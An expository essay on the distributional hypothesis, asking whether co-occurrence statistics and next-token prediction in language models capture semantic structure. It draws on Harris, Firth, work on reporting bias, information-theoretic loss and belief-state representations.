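# Whether Co-occurrence Statistics in Text Reveal Semantic Structure

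## The claim and the terms it uses

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that differences in meaning between words correlate with differences in the contexts where the words occur. Linguists proposed it in the 1950s, and it later became the working assumption behind most computer methods for representing word meaning. Lenci and Sahlgren (2023) give the textbook wording in *Distributional Semantics*: "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings." A lexeme is an item of vocabulary.

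*Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), illustrates the idea with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word finds it in sentences about ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi served over rice, and ongchoi leaves in salty sauces. The reader has seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar contexts, and so guesses that ongchoi is a leafy green. The guess is right as far as cooking goes, but the reader couldn't learn from those contexts that the plant is a relative of morning glory.

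The hypothesis is also a premise in a longer argument about language models, which are systems that assign probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. The argument is that because patterns of word use go with differences in meaning, a large body of text reflects semantic structure, which consists of relations among meanings such as similarity, category, order and entailment. This structure helps make text predictable, so a system that predicts text very well must have learned it. Someone can accept the premise about word use and still doubt that text reflects enough of meaning, or suspect that a good predictor relies on something shallower.

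### Harris and Firth

The classic statement of the premise is *Distributional Structure* (1954), by the linguist Zellig Harris. Harris wanted to describe a language entirely by which parts occur with which other parts, without using history or meaning. He defined an environment of a word as the array of other elements, each in a particular position, that occur with it to make up an utterance. The word's distribution is the sum of all its environments. Because these environments include position, a distribution in Harris's sense contains more information than a count of neighbouring words.

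Harris compares *oculist* with *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. As a corpus (a collection of actual utterances) grows, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same environments. The exceptions are mostly sentences about the words themselves, such as one saying that "oculist" is only a fancier name. *Lawyer* shares some environments with *oculist* but lacks many others, since people seldom say that they have had their eyes examined by the same lawyer for twenty years. Harris wanted to measure how often such sentences occur, or whether speakers would offer *lawyer* if a linguist asked them to fill the gap in the sentence with any words they liked. He did not use truth as the test, because the sentence about the lawyer might be true in some situation.

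Harris drew a rough scale from such comparisons. Two words are synonyms if their environments are almost the same and the exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both words. If they share only some environments, they differ in meaning, roughly in proportion to how much their environments differ. Words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes. But the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to Harris, thought that nobody could establish distributional correlates of meaning differences.

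Harris himself limited the claim. He wrote that the structures of form and meaning are similar in various respects but not identical. Sound change, borrowing and forgotten metaphors can leave a single word with several unrelated meanings, and a person's store of meanings may grow for years while their language stays much the same. A linguist also cannot define a word's meaning in full by listing all its environments, so the method gives only a rough measure of how far two words differ. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, quote an earlier example of his in which the same wording can have two meanings. Someone who "bumped into a pole" may have had a minor accident or may have met a Polish person by chance.

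Harris thought that form and meaning fit together much more closely in connected discourse. The fit is closest in stylised scientific reports and above all in mathematical proofs, where each line has to be a theorem or follow from an earlier line in a prescribed way. So the order of sentences in a proof directly reflects a logical relation. Ordinary talk doesn't have to meet this condition, and its regularities across sentences are weaker. This matters for language models because they train on long stretches of connected text.

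Harris counted only surrounding language as context, and later argued that language has no metalanguage outside itself. The tradition's best-known slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957). He illustrated it with the words that habitually accompany *ass*, in phrases like "you silly ass". Firth held that these accompanying words give only part of a word's meaning. His wider "context of situation" also included the participants, the objects around them and what they were doing, most of which a text corpus leaves out.

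### Evidence of meaning or source of meaning

In *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, Lenci (2008) states the distributional hypothesis as follows: the similarity in meaning between two expressions is a function of the similarity of the linguistic contexts in which they can appear. This relationship can hold for different reasons, and Lenci distinguishes a weak reading of the hypothesis from a strong one.

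On the weak reading, a word's distribution is evidence about its meaning. Whatever meaning is, it constrains which words speakers combine, so an investigator can infer meaning from the combinations. Statisticians call a hidden factor inferred this way a latent variable. Lenci's example is the linguist Beth Levin's classification of English verbs. Levin grouped verbs by the alternative sentence patterns they allow, then looked for the element of meaning common to each group.

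Under the strong reading, a word's distribution helps produce its meaning. In 1991 the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles proposed that people who repeatedly encounter a word form an abstract mental representation of its contexts, and that this representation guides how they use and understand the word. Lenci's survey includes supporting evidence about the verb *cause*, which tends to occur with bad events. Experiments by Onnis and colleagues indicate that this tendency shapes what people expect as they process a sentence.

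Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, makes the more radical claim that distribution constitutes meaning. In his view, distributional models capture the meanings that are "in the text", rather than in people's heads or in the world, and these meanings consist only of relations among words. The position is consistent, but it is complete only because it defines "meaning" narrowly enough to exclude reference and intention.

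The argument about language models can start from the weak reading alone. If meaning shapes word use, then word use carries evidence about meaning, and a predictor can use that evidence no matter where people's meanings came from. The strong reading matters for the further claim that a system that has learned the distribution has meanings of its own as a result. A correlation between contexts and human judgments of similarity, however close, fits both readings. This may be why Lenci and Sahlgren still describe the field as both a practical method and a cognitive hypothesis.

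### Tables of neighbours and word vectors

To study distributions by computer, researchers turn contexts into numbers. The simplest device is a co-occurrence table. Each row stands for a word and each column for a possible neighbour, and the cell where they cross holds the number of times the neighbour appears close by, say within four words on either side. These counts, which Jurafsky and Martin took from Wikipedia, form a small corner of such a table:

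| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

A row of numbers like this is a vector, which gives the coordinates of a point. The points for *cherry* and *strawberry* lie in one direction, and those for *digital* and *information* lie in another. The usual measure of similarity compares the proportions within each row, so it matters little that *cherry* occurs with *pie* seven times as often as *strawberry* does.

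A full row of a co-occurrence table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most of its cells are zero. A static word embedding represents a word with a much shorter list of numbers, called a vector. Each word has the same vector in every context, so *mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device are represented identically. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors through a prediction task instead of by filling in a table, but *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes evidence that they implicitly encode the same distributional patterns.

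Which words come out as similar depends on what one counts. Sahlgren distinguishes words that share neighbours, which can replace one another, like *hungry* and *thirsty* in "the wolf is hungry", from words that share documents, which tend to belong to one topic or story. He built both kinds of model from the same ten million words of high-school-level English and looked up *knife*. When he compared words by the two words on either side, the most similar words included *hammer*, *shovel*, *pencil* and *spoon*. When he compared them by the passages of about 150 words they occurred in, he got *cut*, *blade* and *spoon*, together with *Noni* and *Nimuk*, a boy and his dog in a story where a knife plays a key role.

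So the closeness of two vectors needs careful interpretation. It may reflect a shared topic or, as with Noni, an accident of the corpus. Even opposites may have close vectors, as *good* and *bad* may, because both occur with *news*.

### From pairs of words to whole sequences

Co-occurrence statistics, in the narrow sense, are counts of how often two words appear near each other. The term can also be used in a broad sense for the whole probability distribution over word sequences, which a language model learns to approximate.

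Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model returns a probability for every possible next token, in their example 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the* and very little for *of*. Training repeats this prediction across an enormous body of text, each time adjusting the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

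Predicting one token at a time amounts to more than it may seem, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole sequence of n words. Each factor on the right is the probability of one word given all the words before it. A system that can supply every factor can therefore assign a probability to every possible text.

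A probability distribution over word sequences contains far more information than a table of pair counts. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" yield identical pair counts if the window spans the sentence and ignores order, but a distribution over sequences can make one much more probable than the other. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words. The pair statistics can be computed from the distribution over sequences, but the distribution can't be recovered from the pair statistics, because many distributions share the same ones. So a question about meaning that can't be answered from pair counts might still be answerable from text.

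Counting cannot give the larger distribution either. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences, because people invent new sentences all the time. One remedy is to use less context. A bigram model predicts each word from only the word before it, and its probabilities can be estimated by division. In 9,332 queries to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, *want* followed *i* 827 times out of 2,533, a probability of 0.33. But even in the textbook's table of bigram counts for eight words, chosen because they go together, most of the cells are zero. A model that uses long contexts has to give sensible probabilities to sequences that nobody has ever written, so it has to generalise from the text it has seen, and the dispute is largely over how it does so.

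A model trained to predict words can learn regularities other than semantic structure. Jurafsky and Martin list gaps that a model might learn to fill: *flowers* after a mention of roses, dahlias and peonies, *enormous* after "The room wasn't just big it was", and *he* after "The professor said that". The first reflects a category and the second a scale, but the third reflects who held professorships, or whom writers imagined holding them. Training rewards a model for using any regularity that helps, so we cannot tell from good prediction alone which ones it has used. A model trained only on prediction makes a cleaner test than a commercial chat system, which its developers then train on large sets of instructions and answers.

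### Five levels of meaning

Text might reveal one aspect of meaning and leave another untouched, so it helps to keep five levels apart.

- Similarity: how alike two words are in meaning. In SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings from 0 to 10, *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8.
- Relations among words: the particular way in which two meanings connect. A car is a kind of vehicle, but a vehicle is not a kind of car. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so distance by itself cannot represent this relation.
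- Entailment among sentences: sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. "John drives a car" entails "John drives a vehicle". Put both sentences in the negative and the entailment runs the other way, so knowing how the two nouns are related is not enough.
- Reference: the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. Lenci observes that a person could read many pages about aardvarks without acquiring any skill at recognising one in a zoo.
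- A speaker's intention: what someone means to convey or bring about by an utterance. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to shut the window, whereas someone checking a thermometer may only be reporting the temperature.

Lenci draws on the philosopher Diego Marconi, who divides knowledge of a word's meaning into inferential competence, such as knowing that cats are animals, and referential competence, the ability to match words with things. In 2008, Lenci judged that distributional representations could account for at most part of inferential competence and none of referential competence. He was assessing the word vectors of the time, which recorded co-occurrence mainly in the narrow sense, so his doubts about inference do not automatically apply to systems that learn a distribution over whole sequences. The point about aardvarks applies to any system that has only text,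 however it counts words.

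## Does a text contain what is needed to understand it?

Nobody can learn from text what text doesn't contain. So the argument about language models needs a second premise, that text supplies most of what a reader needs to interpret it. This property is called self-containedness, and it comes in degrees. People have claimed it for language as a system, for single documents and for very large collections of documents. These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one often gives little support to the others. Even if linguists have no choice but to describe language in language, for example, a note on a kitchen table may make sense only to the writer's flatmate.

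### Language with nothing outside it

The claim about the whole system comes from Zellig Harris's later work. A metalanguage is a language in which someone describes another language, as a schoolbook might describe Latin in English. Harris held that language in general has no metalanguage outside itself, because any description of it has to be in some language too. Inventing a notation doesn't help, since somebody has to explain the notation in ordinary words. His reasoning appears in *Quotations on the Poster*, a collection of passages from his writings, and in a review of his book *Language and Information* by Nevin (1988). It runs roughly like this:

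1. Every other science describes its objects in a language separate from those objects. Linguistics can't, because any metalanguage consists of the same kinds of elements as the language under study, combined under the same constraints.
2. A linguist who defines those elements and constraints by appeal to the metalanguage therefore assumes what she set out to define.
3. She can still observe that some combinations of sounds and words occur more often than others. The structure of language has to be found there, in departures from equal probability.
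4. Her description must not add patterns of its own, so she looks for the grammar with the fewest elements and the fewest rules.
5. Speakers use the same departures from equal probability to convey information. So the components of the simplest grammar are also the components of the information in a sentence.

In Harris's grammar, one kind of departure concerns which words can combine at all. For example, *sleep* needs a word for whoever is sleeping. Another kind concerns how often words combine, as *baby* goes with *sleep* far more often than *volcano* does. Nevin describes this second kind as a refinement of the idea of distributional meaning in Harris's 1954 paper.

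Harris thought that some departures carry no information. Nevin's example is "I expect John momentarily". The word *momentarily* can't describe the expecting or John, so it must belong to a dropped verb, such as *arrive*. Speakers can drop *arrive* because it is so likely after *expect* that it adds almost no information. Dropping it changes which words occur together without changing the information. Harris attributed most of the complexity of grammar to such reductions.

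The first four steps make a good case for a method. The fifth is a claim about what the patterns contain, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a metalanguage. A metalanguage is a means of describing language. A child who hears "dog" while a dog licks her hand gets evidence about the word that is neither a description in another language nor a fact about which words occur together.

Langendoen (1994), reviewing Harris's last book, quotes him as granting that learners can use "the occurrence of words in life circumstances that exhibit their meaning". Harris added that such circumstances are enough to identify only certain words and hopelessly inadequate for many others. That seems right for *although* or *theory*. But it also means that human learners can connect a few words to things outside language from the start, while a system that learns only from text cannot.

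Reference raises a similar difficulty. According to Nevin, Harris treated referring as a loose correspondence between the patterns in a text and similar patterns in a set of events. Someone who has only the text can study only one side of that correspondence.

Harris's work on scientific writing gave better evidence for the fifth step. He and his colleagues analysed technical articles, undid the reductions, replaced different ways of saying the same thing with a single wording, and rewrote the statements as standard formulas. The formulas were the same whether the articles were in English, French or another language. So the patterns seem to reflect the science and not the habits of one language, which is good evidence that distribution reveals relations among meanings in this kind of prose. But technical papers were the model case for Harris's theory, since in them a given word mostly either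 can or can't combine with another, with few of the degrees of likelihood found in ordinary language. His "information" also included only literal, objective content, not tone of voice, gesture or the literary uses of words.

### Documents that try to state everything

A description of how language works as a system doesn't settle whether a particular document makes sense by itself. David Olson took up that question in *From Utterance to Text* (1977). He argued that writing had progressed over the centuries towards texts that state their meaning explicitly and unambiguously in words and syntax, and that schooling should lead children in the same direction. His main historical case was the scientific prose of seventeenth-century England. Olson thought the writer's task there was to represent the meaning adequately while relying on "no implicit premises or personal interpretations".

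The thesis that a text contains what is needed to understand it is too strong even for scientific prose, where it should hold best. When James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, they noted that the pairing of its parts suggested a way of copying the genetic material, but they didn't explain in that paper why this mattered. Biologists could see at once that a proposed structure for the genetic material was much more convincing if it could be copied, but other readers had to learn this elsewhere.

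Nystrand (1983), in *The Role of Context in Written Communication*, gives a more general reason to doubt the thesis. In his example, tax lawyers need the key points of the tax rules spelled out in detail, while ordinary taxpayers need the main idea. A text that spells everything out is therefore clearer for the lawyers but more complicated for everyone else. Nystrand concludes that a well-written text balances "what needs to be said and what may be assumed". He also rejects the idea that writing differs from speech by being autonomous, in the sense of spelling everything out.

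If Nystrand is right, whether a text is self-contained depends on the reader. A proof that is complete for a mathematician may be incomprehensible to someone without her training. Olson's thesis might still hold in a weaker form, that some kinds of writing require less shared background than others, and in particular less knowledge of the moment in which they were written. A language model trained only on text has only other documents as background, so whether it has the background it needs depends on whether those documents contain what the writer took for granted.

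### Two movers and a river

Suppose a passer-by overhears two people carrying furniture. One says, "Put it over there, next to the other one." The other replies, "It won't fit. She's moved them." An encyclopedia, by contrast, might contain the sentence "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea."

From the words alone, a system that has learned only from text could infer a good deal about the conversation. It could infer that there are at least two things of the same kind, that the speakers are probably using *it* for the same object, and that a third person's rearranging has left too little room. But the words don't determine which objects these are, where "there" is or who "she" is. Reading more text won't help, because the answers depend on what was in the room, which nobody wrote down.

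The names in the sentence about the Danube refer to the same river, forest and sea wherever the reader is. Someone who has never heard of the Black Forest can look it up. The reader still needs to know that a river "rises" at its source, but can learn that from other texts too.

Encyclopedias also contain sentences that can't be understood alone. An article might name the Danube in one sentence and continue, "It passes through ten countries, more than any other river." Replacing *it* with *the Danube* fixes the second sentence. Eunsol Choi and colleagues defined this kind of rewriting as a task in *Decontextualization* (2021). Annotators saw a Wikipedia sentence in its paragraph and tried to rewrite it so that a reader could understand it without context, while preserving what would make it true. They succeeded with most sentences, often by replacing a pronoun with a name, and marked some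 as impossible to repair.

This is good evidence that encyclopedia prose contains most of the information needed to interpret its own pronouns and shortened names. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because its editors write for strangers. An annotator who had only a transcript of the two movers couldn't rewrite either line to stand alone. Even a sentence that "stands alone" in this sense can be understood only by a reader who knows English and has ordinary general knowledge.

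### A corpus as its own background

A large enough collection of documents might supply that general knowledge as well. One article mentions the Black Forest, another describes it, and a dictionary explains *forest*. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends a view of this kind, taken from the linguist Witold Mańczak. He held that speakers can define most words using other words but must take the meaning of a few as self-evident, or the definitions would be circular. The paper compares these few words to the axioms of a formal system, whose meaning, for most people, is their role in the system. On this view, the right test of a language model is whether it has mastered the relations within its text, and access to the outside world is irrelevant. That standard is reasonable for relations among words, but it doesn't address whether the text also determines what the words refer to.

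The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026), goes further. He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script and find an algorithm that predicts the right half of each tablet from the left half. He thinks the internet and large language models have put us in the same situation. A model has no experience of redness, only the position of *red* relative to *orange*, *blood*, *firetruck* and every other word, but it can learn to talk from this.

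Barenholtz calls language "auto-generative". In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, a recorded conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, he defines auto-generative data as data whose distributional structure is enough to generate more data of the same kind. A model can produce endless new text from a finite corpus. Distribution here has to mean co-occurrence statistics in the broad sense, the probabilities of whole sequences. Today's language models leave little doubt that language is auto-generative.

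Barenholtz also concludes that words don't refer to things in the way philosophers have traditionally supposed, and that people produce language by the same kind of process. Both conclusions are much more controversial. He doesn't deny that perception matters. When he sees Levin and greets him by name, he says, what he sees works like a prompt, and language then continues by its own logic.

Barenholtz's main argument about people is that they use the structure already in language to produce it. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he wrote that language models show this structure is sufficient to generate language. If people relied on other mechanisms instead, such as grammar or grounding (whatever connects words to things outside language), he argued, the structure's presence would be unexplained and extremely surprising.

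But this predictive structure wouldn't be surprising if meaning shapes word use, which is all that the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis requires. Someone with years of arrival logs from a railway station could probably predict tomorrow's arrivals from the logs alone, but the arrivals are predictable because trains run on tracks and to a timetable. Similarly, text could be full of predictive structure because the people who wrote it were perceiving things, referring to them and reasoning about them. Barenholtz also mentions more direct evidence about people, such as their finding predictable words easier to process. This fits the idea that people predict words, but it doesn't show that they do nothing else.

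The greeting example is also a problem for Barenholtz's view. "Hey, there's Michael Levin" may continue a conversation perfectly well, but it is a mistake if the man at the door is someone else. Because Barenholtz lets perception supply the prompt, his account already links the words to a particular person. Whether to call that link reference is partly a matter of terminology. His evidence shows that a system can continue text without such a link, but not that people can do without one.

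Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, accept the auto-generative property but attribute it to the corpus, which they don't consider language. They follow the Oxford linguist Roy Harris (not Zellig Harris), who thought that people make meaning afresh each time they coordinate what to do next in a particular situation. They therefore regard a corpus as an archive of traces left by past communication, with a rich statistical structure that people draw on whenever they speak. They also use the clay tablets to argue against Barenholtz. In their view, the archaeologists could predict every symbol and still not know what the symbols meant, because they have no access to the lives of the people who wrote them.

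The tablets show that predicting a text is different from knowing what it is about. But Bishop and Cowley's larger conclusion, that no amount of scaling can overcome the limits of the archive, depends heavily on their definition of language. If meaning exists only in live activity, no record of that activity can contain it. The argument leaves open how much someone could work out from the record about similarity, category or entailment.

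In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt distinguishes "co-text", the surrounding text, from "context", which is everything that bears on interpretation, including the situation and the people in it. "This is a very insightful paper" may be sincere praise or sarcasm, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Language models work only with co-text, so Durt asks how far it can make up for the context they lack. He concludes that it can do so remarkably well, because the patterns in text come from people who were using language in context.

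Durt doesn't think this amounts to understanding. The computer scientist Christopher Manning pointed out that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai can learn something about it from the description "a traditional Indian oboe", which connects the word to India, reeds and music. Durt replies that this works only because the reader already understands *Indian* and *oboe*. He argues that someone who knew every word only by its relations to other words couldn't understand any of them. But Manning's example still shows that text can relate an unfamiliar word to familiar ones, which is what a claim about semantic structure needs.

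### What writers leave out

How well co-text makes up for missing context depends partly on what people choose to write. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Writers therefore tend to leave out the obvious, which causes reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

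Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (2013), measured the bias with word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. Where they could, they added the number of times that Knext, a program that extracts simple claims about the world from text, had found a relevant claim. These are some of their figures, rounded:

| Expression | Count in web text | Claims found by Knext |
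|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11.6 million | 372,000 |
| breathed | 0.73 million | 41,200 |
| murdered | 2.84 million | 16,900 |
| inhaled | 0.98 million | 5,600 |
| exhaled | 0.17 million | 4,100 |
| blinked | 0.39 million | 22,000 |
| was on time | 0.02 million | 14 |
| was late | 0.37 million | 31,200 |

The web counts don't reflect how often people do things: murder appears about four times as often as breathing, and breathing in appears nearly six times as often as breathing out. Knext's figures put breathing ahead of murder, so the size of the distortion depends on how one extracts facts from text. But Knext's figures are distorted too, with 14 claims about being on time and roughly 31,200 about being late.

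These counts are frequencies of single expressions, which are even cruder than co-occurrence statistics in the narrow sense. A system that learns the probabilities of whole sequences has more information to use. A story in which a diver holds her breath for two minutes and comes up gasping makes sense only if people normally breathe, although that fact doesn't appear in the story. An unstated fact can leave traces in the sentences that depend on it, so a low count doesn't prove that the corpus lacks the information.

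Writers have more reason to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, though anyone who has seen bananas knows they are usually yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested whether language models recover such facts by comparing the models' predictions about the colours of objects with colour mentions in text and with people's judgments. The predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with people's judgments. On average they were also further from those judgments than the text was, amplifying the text's bias by 5.23% for objects with a single typical colour and by 6.26% for objects with several.

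Those models were small by today's standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports a retest that included the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM. They named the typical colours of objects considerably better than smaller models, and their answers were closer to human judgments. The larger models also learned from text, so the information about colour must have been in the text, and the earlier models had failed to extract it. Colour is an easy case, though, because many sentences mention the colours of common things.

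Events seem to be harder. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes models that separated possible events from impossible ones well but were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The paper suggests reporting bias as one explanation. Newspapers report unusual events, such as a man biting a dog, so unlikely events appear in text disproportionately often, and a model may come to rate them as highly as ordinary ones. Impossible events are rarely described, so they get a low probability. If this explanation is right, text is a better guide to what can happen than to how often it happens. The paper also notes that models' ability to generalise had overcome reporting bias to some extent, and that models trained on images as well as text did better on visual facts.

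Adding images doesn't remove the problem, because people write the captions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces some of the reasoning failures of vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, to what people leave out when they describe a picture. The paper examines whether annotators need specific instructions to include this information, and argues that larger models and datasets don't supply it. The finding may not apply to text in general, because captions are short and their readers can already see the picture. Someone writing a long text for readers who can't see what it describes has more reason to be explicit.

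Writing the obvious down can fix some of these omissions. Researchers have built large collections of commonsense statements for this purpose, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* credits these collections with giving models facts that ordinary text lacked. Anyone could add the fact that people breathe, which was missing only because nobody had a reason to mention it, but only someone who was there could have recorded what the two movers were carrying.

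### Which texts supply their own background

The evidence best supports the claim about large corpora, but only for some levels of meaning and some kinds of text. A large corpus contains much of what a reader needs to work out relations among words and to draw inferences about rivers, tax rules or the colours of fruit, because many people write about these things for strangers. The claim holds best for encyclopedias, textbooks and technical papers. It holds least well for private conversation, because the speakers can see what they are talking about and usually nobody else describes it. Letters and text messages, though written, are probably closer to conversation than to encyclopedias.

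Single documents are rarely self-contained in Olson's strict sense. A mathematical proof comes closest, but even a proof relies on definitions its reader learned elsewhere. Zellig Harris's argument gives linguists a good reason to look for structure in the distribution of words, but it can't show that they will find everything there. His own account of reference needs events as well as text, and a bigger corpus doesn't supply the events.

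## Why predicting the next word might require meaning and logic

Even if a large corpus contains much of what a reader needs to interpret it, a language model might learn very little of that information, since its training consists only of predicting the next token. The prediction argument says that a model can't do this well without learning what the text reflects about meaning. It goes roughly as follows:

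1. What people write depends on things that the text doesn't show directly, such as what the words mean, what the writer believes and wants, and what has happened. These are latent variables.
2. The text so far is evidence about these variables, and the variables affect which words come next.
3. Using this evidence improves a model's predictions, and training favours whatever improves them.
4. There are far too many possible texts to memorise. So a model of limited size can predict unfamiliar text well only by inferring the latent variables, or by doing something equivalent.
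5. Therefore a model that predicts text well enough has learned semantic and logical structure.

### Versions of the argument

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, the computer scientist Julian Michael (2020) responds to the claim that meaning can't be learned from text because it isn't in the text. Michael points out that the same could be said of any latent variable, yet statistical models learn latent variables all the time.

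He gives an example from computer code, where programmers write tests with commands such as `assertEquals`, followed by an expression and the value it should have. Suppose a program defines a function `twice` that doubles a number, and a later line begins `assertEquals(twice(7),`. The next token is almost certainly 14. Nobody has to teach the model that this line is special, because working out what the function returns is part of predicting the next token.

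The linguist Christopher Potts argued in an October 2020 blog post that there is "no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve understanding, according to Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) credit Potts and Michael with the idea that logic affects which sentences appear together, and note that it echoes Harris. In their example, someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is consistent and informative. A model that gives all three continuations the right probabilities must be sensitive to contradiction and redundancy, although real writers are redundant more often than this example suggests.

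Predicting the next word might also require inferring something about the writer, because a model's training text comes from many people with different beliefs and goals. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer from the start of a document what kind of person is likely to have written it, and that this inference can influence the continuation much as a writer's intentions would.

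Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, express a similar idea as an equation. If w is what a writer believes about the world, the probability of a text is an average over all possible writers:

P(text) = Σ P(w) × P(text | w), summed over w

One of their examples is the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." A legendary Viking is much more likely to produce it than someone reviewing a coffee maker. The rules of probability then give the next word:

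P(next word | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next word | text, w), summed over w

So a perfect predictor gives the same probabilities as a reader who first works out who is probably writing and then considers what each possible writer would say next. The equation doesn't require the predictor to go through those two steps. The same paper proves that, under strong assumptions about speakers, a perfect model's probabilities also determine which sentences entail which others.

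The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network learns more about the world as its predictions improve. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

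Sutskever's claim is stronger than Michael's or Potts's. They argued mainly that nothing prevents a model from learning about meaning from text, whereas he thinks a model must learn about meaning to predict well.

### What a missed inference costs

The usual measure of prediction error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and 0 bits if it gave 1.

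Let P be the true distribution of text and Q the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ P log₂ Q = −Σ P log₂ P + Σ P log₂ (P/Q)

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence between text and model

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. So a model can improve its predictions only by reducing the divergence.

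The same mathematics gives the cost of overlooking something. Let X be the next token, Z some feature of the preceding text, such as the clues in a novel, and C the rest of the preceding text. A model that ignores Z has to pay at least this much extra, on average:

H(X | C) − H(X | C, Z)

Here H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the next token when one knows only C. The difference is the number of bits by which also knowing Z reduces this uncertainty, and it is zero if Z doesn't help. Training rewards learning a spelling rule, a cliché or a logical relation only to the extent that it makes the text more predictable.

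Suppose Sutskever's novel has four suspects. A model that can't use the clues might give each a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits when the detective says the name. A model that follows the clues and gives the right name a probability of 0.97 has a loss of only about 0.04 bits. If it gives one suspect a probability of 0.97 in every novel but picks the wrong one in 3% of them, its average loss rises to about 0.24 bits, which is still much less than 2.

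But names like this are rare. If one token in 10,000 depends on such an inference, making it correctly lowers the average prediction loss by about 0.0002 bits per token. A larger corpus contains more of these cases but also more of everything else, so their share of the total possible reduction in loss stays the same.

This calculation probably understates the incentive, because following the plot helps a model predict text well before the last page. A model that tracks who was in the library, and who lied about it, can better predict the dialogue and the detective's next questions. Similar inferences help with court reports, gossip and history. The total incentive is the sum of all these improvements in prediction, though nobody can tell how large it is from the argument alone.

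### Histories that imply different futures

There is a more formal version of the argument in computational mechanics, a theory that researchers first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come later:

h and h′ belong together if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

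These groups are called causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that optimal prediction requires distinguishing histories from different groups, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues report in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Because the definition concerns the whole future, an optimal predictor may have to distinguish two histories even if they give the same probabilities for the next token.

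Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an arbitrary point doesn't know where in the cycle they are. If they see 01, the next bit must be the random one. If they see 10, it is equally likely that the 0 was random and the fixed 0 comes next, or that the 1 was random and the fixed 1 comes next. So in both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

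Now suppose the next bit is 0. The bit after that is certain to be 0 if the reader had seen 01, and certain to be 1 if the reader had seen 10. A reader who remembered only the next-bit probabilities could not tell these cases apart.

A convenient way to keep this information is a belief state, which lists the probability of each possible position in the cycle. After 01 the reader is certain of the position, while after 10 the probability is split equally between two positions. Each new token x changes the belief state η to a new one, η′, by Bayes' rule:

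η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state while producing x. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Belief states are lists of numbers, so they can be treated as points in space. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that histories with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about the future. This resembles the distributional hypothesis, but concerns whole histories instead of words.

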